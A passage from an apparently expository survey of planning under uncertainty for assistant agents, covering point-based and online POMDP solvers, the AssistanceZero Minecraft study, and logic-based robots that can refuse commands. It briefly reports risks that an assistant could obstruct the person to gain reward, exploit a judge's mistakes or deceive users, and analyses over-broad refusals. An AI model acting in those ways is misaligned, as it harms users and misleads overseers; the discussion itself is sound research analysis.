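In the guest example, suppose the list contains the vectors (10, −10) for serving tea and (−10, 10) for serving coffee, where the first number is for a guest who wants tea. At even odds, the answer "tea" contributes (9, 0) and the answer "coffee" contributes (0, 9). After subtracting the penalty, asking has the vector (8, 8) and is worth 8. If the assistant waits, it observes nothing new, so it must use the same vector from the list for both kinds of guest. Waiting therefore has the vector (9, −9) or (−9, 9), and either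 is worth 0 at even odds. A single update is enough to show that the assistant should ask. QMDP gets this wrong because it calculates values as if the assistant could serve each kind of guest the right drink before it can tell them apart.

PBVI starts from the initial belief and alternates between updating the vectors and adding new beliefs. It can find new beliefs by simulating actions and observations, so it plans only for beliefs the agent could reach. Pineau and colleagues compare five ways to choose new beliefs, and the most effective adds those that should reduce the possible error most. The user can stop the algorithm at any time and use the best policy found so far.

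For a given number of steps, the error in PBVI's value function is at most

(R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)².

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to its nearest neighbour in B, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs' probabilities. Stopping after t steps adds an error that shrinks in proportion to γ^t. Abel and colleagues asked for guarantees of this kind.

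In the guest example, the formula gives 2,000δ. If every belief were reachable, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take about 2,000 evenly spaced beliefs, even with only two possible preferences. But an assistant that starts at even odds and gets true answers can reach only three beliefs: even odds, certainty of tea and certainty of coffee. If B contains all three, δ is 0. The method's accuracy therefore depends much more on which beliefs the agent can reach than on how many beliefs are possible.

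The bound assumes finite sets of states, actions and observations, a correct model, and exact belief updates. It applies to the estimated values and does not guarantee that the policy improves each time PBVI adds beliefs. In one of the maze tests, the policy temporarily got worse.

Pineau and colleagues also tested PBVI on a game of tag with 870 states. A robot searches for a person who usually moves away from it, and it can see the person only when they are in the same square. Each move has a reward of −1, a successful tag earns 10, and a failed one loses 10. One step of exact planning could produce over 10²⁰ vectors. PBVI needed fewer than 100 beliefs to do better than QMDP, and its performance levelled off at about 250 beliefs.

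*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) goes further by concentrating on beliefs that the agent could reach under an optimal policy. In the tiger problem, an agent that keeps listening can reach infinitely many beliefs, but one that follows the optimal policy reaches only five, because it opens a door as soon as either side leads by two growls.

The optimal policy isn't known in advance, so SARSOP keeps a lower and an upper limit on the value of each belief. It explores the actions with the highest upper limits, updates both limits along the way, and discards an action once its upper limit falls below another action's lower limit. In the guest example, the upper limit for waiting starts at 9, the QMDP value. Updates lower it to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and then to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Asking is worth at least 8, so SARSOP can now discard waiting. The gap between the two limits at the initial belief is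 the most that the policy's value could fall short of the optimal value.

Point-based solvers have handled some robot tasks with up to 100,000 states. But they represent the value function with vectors that have an entry for every state, and these vectors get very long when the hidden state combines many preferences. In Ko and colleagues' dialogue tests, the point-based solver SARSOP could not load the problem with 9.8 million combinations.

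### Searching from the current belief

The methods above plan before the agent acts. An online planner instead waits until the agent has to choose, then searches only the futures that could follow from its current belief. Ross and colleagues point out that this suits tasks whose reward function changes regularly, since an offline solver would have to start again after each change. But the agent may have only a second or so to plan. They suggest combining the two approaches by calculating rough values in advance and using them at the end of each search. An exact search d steps deep multiplies the largest error in those values by at most γ^d, so seven steps at least halve it when γ is 0.9.

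An exact search soon becomes too large, so POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, samples possible futures. It represents the belief as a collection of possible states and needs only a simulator of the problem. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Draw a state from the collection.
2. Choose an action that has done well in earlier simulations or that the search has rarely tried, and let the simulator produce the next state, observation and reward.
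3. Repeat this along the branch for that action and observation until the search reaches a new branch, then estimate the rest with a simple policy.
4. Update the average reward of every action along the way.

After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. It then receives a real observation and keeps the simulated states that led to the same observation as its new belief.

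POMCP's estimates approach the correct values as the number of simulations grows. But *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) finds that POMCP often runs too few simulations of actions that gather information, because their benefits come later. Suppose that, after asking the guest, the search at first serves tea or coffee at random. Asking then averages −1, while serving a drink immediately averages 0, so the search simulates asking less often. The average for asking rises to 8 only after the search has learned to match the drink to the answer.

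DESPOT limits the search by drawing a fixed number of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that determines every later chance event. The search tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in these scenarios. With 4 actions, 10 observations and 5 steps, a full tree has about 102 million endpoints, whereas a DESPOT tree with 100 scenarios has at most 102,400. Because a large plan could fit coincidences in the sample, DESPOT also penalises plan size.

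Both methods can overlook rare preferences. If one guest in 1,000 has a dangerous allergy to the tea, a sample of 100 guests has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including no one with the allergy. A search based on such a sample will treat the tea as safe, even if serving it to an allergic guest is worth −100,000, which makes the expected loss 100. Designers can reduce this risk by sampling many more guests, or by deliberately including dangerous cases and correcting for their frequency.

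The table summarises the guarantees.

| Method | Guarantee if the model is correct |
|---|---|
| QMDP | Its estimate is never below the best achievable value |
| PBVI | Its estimate is within (R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)² of the best value for the same number of steps |
| SARSOP | The best value at the initial belief lies between its two limits |
| POMCP | Its estimates approach the best values as the number of simulations grows |
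| DESPOT | With enough scenarios, its plan is very likely to be almost as good as the best small plan |

These guarantees compare a policy with the best one for the same model, so they don't cover errors in the model itself. A host who never considered that a guest might want water could have a policy with no approximation error and still serve tea to a guest who wants water.

### An assistant that builds houses

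The assistance games that researchers solved before 2025 usually had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study one with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, which gives each of them over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment.

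The preference parameter θ is the finished house. The shared reward is the reduction in the number of actions still needed to complete it, so a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign.) Some help, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, requires much less knowledge of θ than other help, such as adding decorations.

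Laidlaw and colleagues first hold the person's policy fixed, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP. Their simulated person imitates recordings of real players. They then train the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. A neural network plays many games, and PPO adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

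PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but it barely helped the person when it couldn't. A block that is correct with probability q has an immediate expected reward of 2q − 1, so placing blocks is worthwhile only if the assistant is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so in its early games it mainly learns not to place blocks. To do better, it would have to learn to predict the house while also learning to act on its predictions. The reward is a noisy signal for learning either, because it also depends on what the person does and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong.

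Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, along with some other changes, improved PPO slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Separating prediction from planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good each position is. The search also requires the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden θ, so AssistanceZero's network also uses the history of the game to predict what the person will do next and which block belongs at each location.

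The second prediction replaces a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses with 11,000 numbers, ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations. Separate probabilities cannot represent that the walls are either all brick or all wood. But the reward is a sum over locations, so the probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of the next action. When the person places a brick, the network can revise its predictions for the rest of the wall.

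To choose an action, the assistant runs a search similar to POMCP:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that the network suggests, that have done well so far, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward from the predicted blocks. The person's action is evidence about the house, so the search evaluates that action with the predictions made after it. The assistant's own action is not evidence, so the earlier predictions are enough.
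4. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the future reward and updates the averages along the path.

The network then learns from the completed games to suggest the actions that the search favored and to predict the rewards, the person's actions and the house in each game. It can learn to predict the house because the training program has the plan of every house.

The table shows average results for 1,000 simulated games with houses that the assistant had not seen during training.

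| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search only in training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that the trained network does just as well without any search. Search helps by giving the network better examples to learn from during training. The network also needs memory. In a separate test, a version that could not remember earlier steps contributed −0.6% of the house instead of 25.2%, so it did slightly more harm than good.

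### Which simulated person?

An assistant trained with one simulated person may not suit real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. The table shows three of them. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicted the actions of people building alone.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO to earn reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
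| Imitation of real players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model approximates the noisily rational person of earlier sections. It builds much faster than people and predicts their actions very badly. Assistants trained with reward-based models like this one performed worst when paired with other models. The pure imitation model predicts people's actions best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate. The combined model comes close to people on both measures, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

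With this simulated person, the assistant reduced the number of building actions from 245 to 179, but the completed share of the house rose only from 90.0% to 92.6% (± 2.4 points). The nine-point gain in the first test therefore depended partly on its simulated person leaving much of the house unfinished.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an assistant trained in roughly the way developers train language models. It first learned to predict people's actions from 10,000 simulated games, then to imitate a human expert assisting other players. It built only 2.9% of the house. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since this assistant had just nine recorded games of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply here because people would have to judge individual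 moves.

### Tests with real players

Sixteen people took part in the final experiment. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied between participants to offset the effect of practice, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

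| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The paper describes AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert in one place and well short of the expert in another. The ratings fit the second description better, although they come from a small group and involve only one expert.

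The experiment shows that an assistant can act usefully under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. It doesn't show how close the assistant came to the best possible policy, since nobody can calculate that policy and AssistanceZero has no error bound. The conditions were also more favourable than in most assistance problems. The training program could score every action exactly by comparing the building with a known plan. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant had learned from a suitable prior. The players could see a complete plan that never changed. The assistant couldn't ask questions in words, so the results reveal little about whether it would know when to ask one.

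Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models the same way. The actions would be the messages in a conversation, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions and to have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would not rely on the user's opinion. However, the judge could make mistakes that counting misplaced blocks would avoid, and the assistant could learn to exploit them during training.

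## How does the approach compare with agents specified in logic?

AssistanceZero leaves a finished wall alone only because it predicts that breaking it would lose reward, not because a rule forbids it. A designer who wants firmer control can write a logic-based specification, which uses formulas and inference rules to determine which goals or actions an agent may adopt. Abel and colleagues offered their POMDP as an alternative to such systems, but their criticisms apply better to some of these systems than to others.

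### Rules for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a robot that can turn down an order. Before it agrees, it checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether its social role obliges it to obey, and whether the action would violate a norm. A single rule combines the last two checks:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

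Here α is the robot and φ is what the person wants it to bring about. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about (obl) and is not permitted to refuse (per). An order from a supervisor creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. The robot is permitted to refuse if the action could harm anyone.

In a demonstration, a person tells a robot standing at an edge to walk forward. The robot has no beliefs about danger, so it adopts the goal. A sonar check inside its walking routine stops it, and it replies that there is no support ahead. The check also adds this fact to the robot's beliefs. When the person repeats the order, the robot can prove that walking is unsafe, so it refuses without trying. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot walks because the rule about edges allows exceptions.

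The first order shows a weakness of the rule. The robot assumes it isn't permitted to refuse unless it can prove that it is, so when it doesn't know whether an order is dangerous, it treats the order as safe. Only the separate sonar check kept it from falling.

The later paper *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, treats when to reject a command and how to reject it as separate problems.

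### Codes of obligation

Deontic logic adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The robots must also perform every obligatory action, as long as the available actions don't conflict.

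Bringsjord and colleagues use the example of a hospital ward with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support, and the other a patient who needs an expensive painkiller. The robots could harm the patients by ending the life support to obtain organs for five other people, or by delaying the painkiller to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues write down four candidate codes and check whether each one implies that both patients get proper care. Only the code that binds both robots passes. A code that only requires the second robot to give the painkiller fails, because it implies nothing about the life support.

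They acknowledge that people will sometimes break their obligations, and that this can make a code contradict itself. They illustrate the problem with a paradox by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Let O mean "it ought to be that", let s mean that a surgeon named Jones operates, and let t mean that he tells the patient he will operate. Four statements describe the situation:

- O(s): Jones ought to operate.
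- O(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
- ¬s → O(¬t): if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
- ¬s: he doesn't operate.

In standard deontic logic, O(s → t) and O(s) imply O(t). But ¬s and ¬s → O(¬t) imply O(¬t), and an axiom rules out O(t) and O(¬t) both holding. The situation is possible, but its description in the logic is inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that acts on proofs of permissibility could prove that any action is permissible. Other deontic logics avoid the paradox, and Bringsjord and colleagues were working on automating them.

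A POMDP doesn't have this problem. If the surgeon fails to operate, the world is in a worse state, and the policy still specifies the best action from there.

### Agents with intentions

Belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents take their structure from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. Rao and Georgeff developed this account into a logic and a family of working systems in the 1990s. A BDI agent has beliefs, goals and a library of plans. Each plan specifies its triggering event, the conditions under which it applies, and the steps to take. When the agent adopts a plan, it becomes an intention, and the agent normally keeps to it until the plan succeeds, fails or loses its purpose.

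This commitment saves computation because a BDI agent reconsiders only when something important changes, while a POMDP policy in effect makes a new decision after every observation. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often a BDI agent should reconsider, using a simulated grid where targets appear and disappear. Agents that finished their current plan before reconsidering did better when the grid changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast.

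### One command, two robots

Suppose a person tells a household robot to throw out the papers on her desk, and one of them is a child's drawing. The robot doesn't know whether she wants to keep it.

A rule-based robot in the style of Briggs and Scheutz has an obligation to obey, but its designer has given it permission to refuse an action that could destroy a keepsake. If its perception system has labelled the drawing a possible keepsake, the robot refuses and explains why. The person can then reply that she doesn't need the drawing, which creates an exception, and the robot throws the papers out. If the drawing has no such label, the robot throws the papers out immediately.

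For a POMDP robot, the preference parameter θ records whether she wants the drawing, and q is the robot's probability that she does. Throwing out papers she doesn't want is worth 2, and throwing out a drawing she wanted is worth −20. Leaving everything on the desk is worth 0. Asking has a reward of −0.5 and produces a true answer, and if she wants the drawing, the robot then leaves the desk alone. Without discounting, the options are worth:

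- throw out at once: 2(1 − q) − 20q = 2 − 22q;
- ask first: 2(1 − q) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 2q;
- leave everything: 0.

| Probability that she wants the drawing | Throw out at once | Ask first | Leave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.78 | 1.48 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −9.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −15.60 | −0.10 | 0 |

The POMDP robot throws the papers out if q is below 0.025, leaves them if q is above 0.75, and otherwise asks.

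The rule-based robot can do almost as well if a refusal takes no more of the person's time than a question. Refusing and waiting for her reply is then also worth 1.5 − 2q, which is never more than 0.5 below the best option. But the robot needs the label to do this, and without it gets −9 instead of 0.5 at q = 0.5.

The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a possible keepsake. A strict definition misses some drawings, while one that covers anything the person might conceivably want makes the robot object to throwing out every old receipt too. If she gives 40 separate orders to throw out receipts, and wants each receipt with probability 0.001, these objections lower the total by about 19.

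### Can a rule-based agent learn what is right?

Abel and colleagues claim that "active ethical learning and decision making under ethical uncertainty" lie outside the scope of a symbolic framework like that of Briggs and Scheutz. They make similar objections to the deontic logic of Bringsjord and colleagues. The claim is largely correct for the robot at the edge. The promise to catch it changes what the robot believes about its situation, but the robot can't discover a norm its designers left out.

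However, the hospital robots do make decisions under ethical uncertainty. If their automated reasoning can't determine what the code requires, they must suspend the action and consult people. They treat all such cases alike, whether a mistake would be trivial or fatal.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which goes further and learns a rule from examples. It advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx scores each option on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for avoiding harm because the patient will probably die, but +2 for autonomy because the decision is fully the patient's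 own. The ethicists judged that the worker should accept the refusal.

The program uses such verdicts to learn when one option takes priority over another. It does this through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Four of the 18 possible cases, with their reversed versions as negative examples, were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. Under this principle, a worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or forgo a large benefit.

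Anderson and colleagues rejected a simple weighting of the duties because it could not express such relationships. A POMDP's reward function can express them because it can assign any number to each combination of scores.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that MedEthEx learns but object that its designers must supply the duties in advance. Their own approach likewise requires its designers to supply the candidate utility functions.

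The more important difference is that MedEthEx doesn't choose the cases it learns from. A trainer supplies them and can include only those on which ethicists agree. MedEthEx also doesn't estimate the probability that the principle is wrong, so it can't calculate whether another case would be worth an ethicist's time.

Logic itself doesn't prevent this calculation. Epistemic logics can express that an agent doesn't know whether something is true, or what it knows about another agent's knowledge. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses a deontic calculus. Researchers have used dialects of this calculus to formalise the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person is mistaken. In 1999, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque added degrees of belief to a logic of action, so that an agent can update its probabilities by Bayes' rule when its sensors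 are unreliable.

An epistemic robot that follows the rule "if you don't know whether she wants the drawing, ask" would ask at q = 0.01 and at q = 0.8, where the POMDP robot does not. A rule to ask only when q is between 0.025 and 0.75 would match the POMDP robot's behaviour, but someone has to derive those limits from probabilities, rewards and the value of the answer. If the logical agent derives them itself, by comparing the expected reward of every plan, it is solving a POMDP written in logical notation. Abel and colleagues' claim therefore holds only for logical systems without probabilities and utilities.

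### Guarantees, explanations and prohibitions

Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs to tests because a robot can pass every test and still fail the next time. A proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. But their hospital proof assumes that the robots meet certain strict obligations, so it shows that the ethical code is adequate, not that the robots will follow it. It also can't protect a patient if a sensor reports the wrong fact.

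A POMDP solution guarantees the highest expected reward under its model. Expected reward is an average, so even if the model is correct, the robot may throw out a treasured drawing on a particular day.

Logical agents are often easier to inspect. When the robot at the edge refuses, an engineer can trace the refusal back through the safety rule to the sonar reading. But Briggs and Scheutz had to write by hand the code that turns failed checks into spoken explanations. Proofs also vary in readability. Bringsjord and colleagues recommend natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue, because people find the output of many automatic provers impenetrable.

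The POMDP robot can justify its question by comparing three numbers (1.30 for asking, −0.20 for throwing the papers out and 0 for leaving them). For a large problem, these numbers come from thousands of vectors or a neural network. Abel and colleagues list explaining such reasoning briefly in words as an open problem.

The approaches also differ in what designers must specify in advance. For a rule-based robot, they must define every relevant category, norm and exception, including what counts as a keepsake. They can leave the person's preference unspecified in a POMDP robot, but it needs a prior, an observation model and rewards on a common scale. Vague knowledge may be easier to write as a rule, since a designer can forbid something without estimating how bad it is.

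The difference is clearest with absolute prohibitions. If throwing out a wanted drawing is worth −M, the POMDP robot throws the papers out without asking whenever q is below 0.5/M, which is 0.025 for M = 20 and one in two million for M = 1,000,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty rules out the risk entirely. An infinite penalty doesn't work either if every option carries some tiny chance of disaster, because all the options are then equally bad.

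A deontic code can forbid an action regardless of its consequences. In Cake or Death, it could rule out killing before the agent asked anyone. Such a prohibition is a safeguard if the designers are right about it and an obstacle otherwise.

There is little experimental evidence on which approach works better. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning published before January 2024. They list only two papers that use POMDPs and 22 that modify the reward function. Teams rarely used the same test problems, and they usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no representation of ethics rather than with another ethical design.

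### What does logical planning cost?

A robot can very quickly check a command against a small set of simple rules, but this check covers only the immediate action. A logical agent that has to plan ahead under uncertainty faces the same difficulties as a POMDP solver.

In contingent planning, the agent looks for a plan that is certain to reach its goal, with branches for different observations. Instead of probabilities, it keeps track of the set of states that are still possible. Rintanen completed the basic complexity results in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004):

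| What the agent can observe | Complexity of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| The full state | EXP-complete |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | 2-EXP-complete |

EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory, and 2-EXP allows doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The growth is this fast because planners describe states by listing true-or-false facts. Five facts distinguish 32 states, which can form about 4.3 billion different sets that the agent might consider possible. Since 2-EXP is provably larger than EXP, no exponential-time algorithm solves every problem in the last row.

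These results show that removing the probabilities does not make planning with hidden states easy. They don't show that contingent planning is harder than solving the POMDPs in the earlier section on exact solutions. The PSPACE result there assumes an explicit list of states and a short horizon, whereas here the description is compact and the plan can be extremely long. A POMDP written in the same compact form is also harder to solve.

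Epistemic planning allows goals about knowledge, such as "she knows where the drawing is, but her brother doesn't know that she knows". Bolander and Andersen showed in 2011 that whether a plan exists is decidable for a single agent but undecidable in general for several. With several agents, actions can create ever deeper layers of knowledge about knowledge, so no algorithm can always determine when to stop searching. Interactive POMDPs avoid this problem by fixing the number of levels in advance.

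Designers can also combine the two approaches by giving a POMDP agent a logical objective instead of a reward function. Small details of the objective then determine whether an algorithm can decide if a suitable policy exists. The table assumes an explicit list of states and no time limit.

| Objective | Does a suitable policy exist? |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal with probability 1 | EXP-complete |
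| Reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 | Undecidable |
| Return to the goal for ever with probability 1 | EXP-complete |
| Return to the goal for ever with probability above 0 | Undecidable |

An algorithm can settle the first objective because the answer depends only on which events are possible. The second also depends on their exact probabilities, so it falls under the undecidability results described earlier. Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved the last result in 2008. To return for ever with positive probability, an agent may need unlimited memory, because it may have to take more care each time so that its risks of failure shrink fast enough. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol later showed that an exponential-time algorithm can decide whether an agent with finite memory can achieve such objectives with probability 1, or with positive probability.

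Deontic reasoning can also require a lot of computation. First-order logic, which can express terms such as "every patient", is undecidable, so a prover may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Bringsjord and colleagues translate their deontic logics into first-order logic so that they can use fast existing provers. They estimate that a realistic robot would need at most about four million formulas, which they consider manageable. They acknowledge that reasoning in more expressive logics will be slower.

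### Agents that read each other's programs

Some logical agents reason about programs instead of ethical codes. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An interactive POMDP agent predicts the other's action from its model of the other, independently of its own choice. If it expects cooperation with probability c, its expected score is 2c if it cooperates and 1 + 2c if it defects, so it always defects.

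In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues let the programs read each other's source code. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem resolves this by showing that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

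Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof, cooperate and get 2 each. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because a sound system never proves that the defector will cooperate.

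This method works only if each program can read the other's code and search for long enough. People can't provide proofs about their own behaviour, so a household assistant couldn't use the method with them. The method does show that an agent can gain by recognising a connection between its own choice and someone else's, a connection the usual interactive POMDP leaves out.

### When the agent is part of the world

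Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that models like the POMDP place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controls and learns about it only from the screen. Nothing else in the game can affect the player, and the time the player spends thinking has no effect on the game.

A real robot is part of the physical world, and so is the process that updates its belief and chooses its actions. The state in Burning Room can record that fire has destroyed the robot, but it doesn't include that process. The model therefore omits events such as a person editing the reward function, a memory fault altering the belief, or a search finishing too late. Designers can add particular events of this kind to the state, but they can't add a complete and exact model of the whole world, because the agent would have to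 contain a complete model of itself.

An agent that does reason about its own program has other problems. Suppose it can take either 5 or 10 dollars. It looks for a proof of what it would get in each case and takes the better option. Consider the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If the agent finds a proof of this, it takes the 5. Both halves of the statement are then true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it, and if it finds this proof first, it takes the smaller amount.

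A POMDP agent takes the 10 because its transition probabilities and rewards specify the result of each action separately, including actions it will never take. The separation between agent and environment that Demski and Garrabrant criticise therefore makes this choice easy. For a household robot, the separation may be a good approximation most of the time. It is least reliable when others can predict or copy the agent, or when the agent's actions affect its own program.

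### Beliefs about what follows

The POMDP also assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose the person wants to keep only tax-deductible receipts. The robot knows the tax code and can read the receipt, but needs an hour of calculation to work out whether the receipt qualifies. The answer is the same in every state consistent with what the robot knows, so a perfect Bayesian agent would already be certain of it and would assign no value to the calculation. A real robot is uncertain and must decide whether the calculation is worth an hour.

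Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Standard epistemic logics also make it, because in them an agent that knows p and knows that p implies q automatically knows q. A working theorem prover is not logically omniscient, since it has only the proofs it has found so far.

A designer can work around the problem by treating the receipt's status as a hidden fact and the calculation as an action that reveals it. The robot then needs a prior for a question whose answer already follows from what it knows. Probability theory gives no basis for choosing that prior, because any value between 0 and 1 contradicts the robot's other beliefs.

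*Logical Induction* by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) provides a standard for such beliefs. Each day, the reasoner gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which acts as the statement's probability. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. Traders are polynomial-time programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

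Suppose the reasoner sets prices for a long series of statements, each of the form "this distant digit of π is 7." If no fast program can find a pattern in these digits, the prices must settle near 0.1. If they stayed at 0.3, a trader could keep selling shares for an average profit of about 0.2 each. When the reasoner works out a digit, the price of that statement can move to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the long run the prices form a consistent probability distribution, and that the reasoner learns to trust many kinds of provable statements long before it can prove them.

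The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use. Most of its guarantees concern the long run and don't limit how wrong the prices can be on a given day. The theory covers only beliefs. It could supply the robot's prior about a receipt, but the robot would still need rewards and a planning method to decide whether an hour of calculation was worthwhile.

### Combining rules with decision processes

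In 2006, Simari and Parsons showed how to translate the intentions of a BDI agent into a policy for an MDP, and a policy back into intentions. To get an intention from a policy, one follows the policy from the present state and records the actions it prescribes. To get a policy from intentions, one assigns each planned action to the state in which the agent would take it. These translations preserve behaviour, but they don't make a BDI agent's plans optimal. If states are hidden, an intention would have to branch on what the agent observes, like the policy trees in the first section.

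DTGolog, which Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues introduced in 2000, lets a programmer specify part of the agent's behaviour and leave the rest to optimisation. A program might tell a robot to tidy five rooms in whatever order has the highest expected reward. The planner would compare 120 orders, rather than the 100 million sequences possible if it chose freely among ten actions for eight steps. The programmer can also leave out every branch in which the robot throws away a drawing. The original version assumes that the robot sees the state, but Rens, Ferrein and van der Poel extended it to POMDPs in 2008.

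Other researchers keep the reward function and add moral rules as constraints. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, have the agent solve

maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π),

where V^π is the value of the policy for the task and ρ(π) is true if the policy is morally acceptable. One version forbids any action that has a non-zero probability of leading to a forbidden state. Another assigns penalties to neglected duties and limits the expected total. Keeping the task separate from the moral rule avoids having to choose an exchange rate between them. Svegliato and colleagues call the value the agent gives up by obeying the rule the price of morality. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and needed less time with this method than when they modified the decision model directly.

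Their examples use MDPs, although they suggest that the method could also use POMDPs. In the desk example, if q is 0.01 and the robot must never throw out a drawing the person wants, it can no longer throw the papers out at once. It asks instead, and its expected reward falls by 0.30, from 1.78 to 1.48.

Now suppose that the person's answers are wrong 1% of the time and that the robot can ask only once. Even if she says she doesn't want the drawing, there is a small risk that she does, so only policies that leave the papers on the desk satisfy the rule. The value lost by following the rule rises to 1.78. If leaving the papers also carried a slight risk, perhaps because the window was open, no policy would satisfy the rule. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and recommend that its developer reconsider the design.

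A designer could instead allow a risk of up to 0.001. Asking and then following the answer destroys a wanted drawing with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the robot can do this, for an expected reward of about 1.46. But the best policy would use up the remaining tolerance. About 9% of the time, chosen at random, the robot would throw the papers out without asking, which raises the average reward to about 1.49 and the overall risk to the limit of 0.001. A limit on average risk therefore permits behavior that many people would not consider careful.

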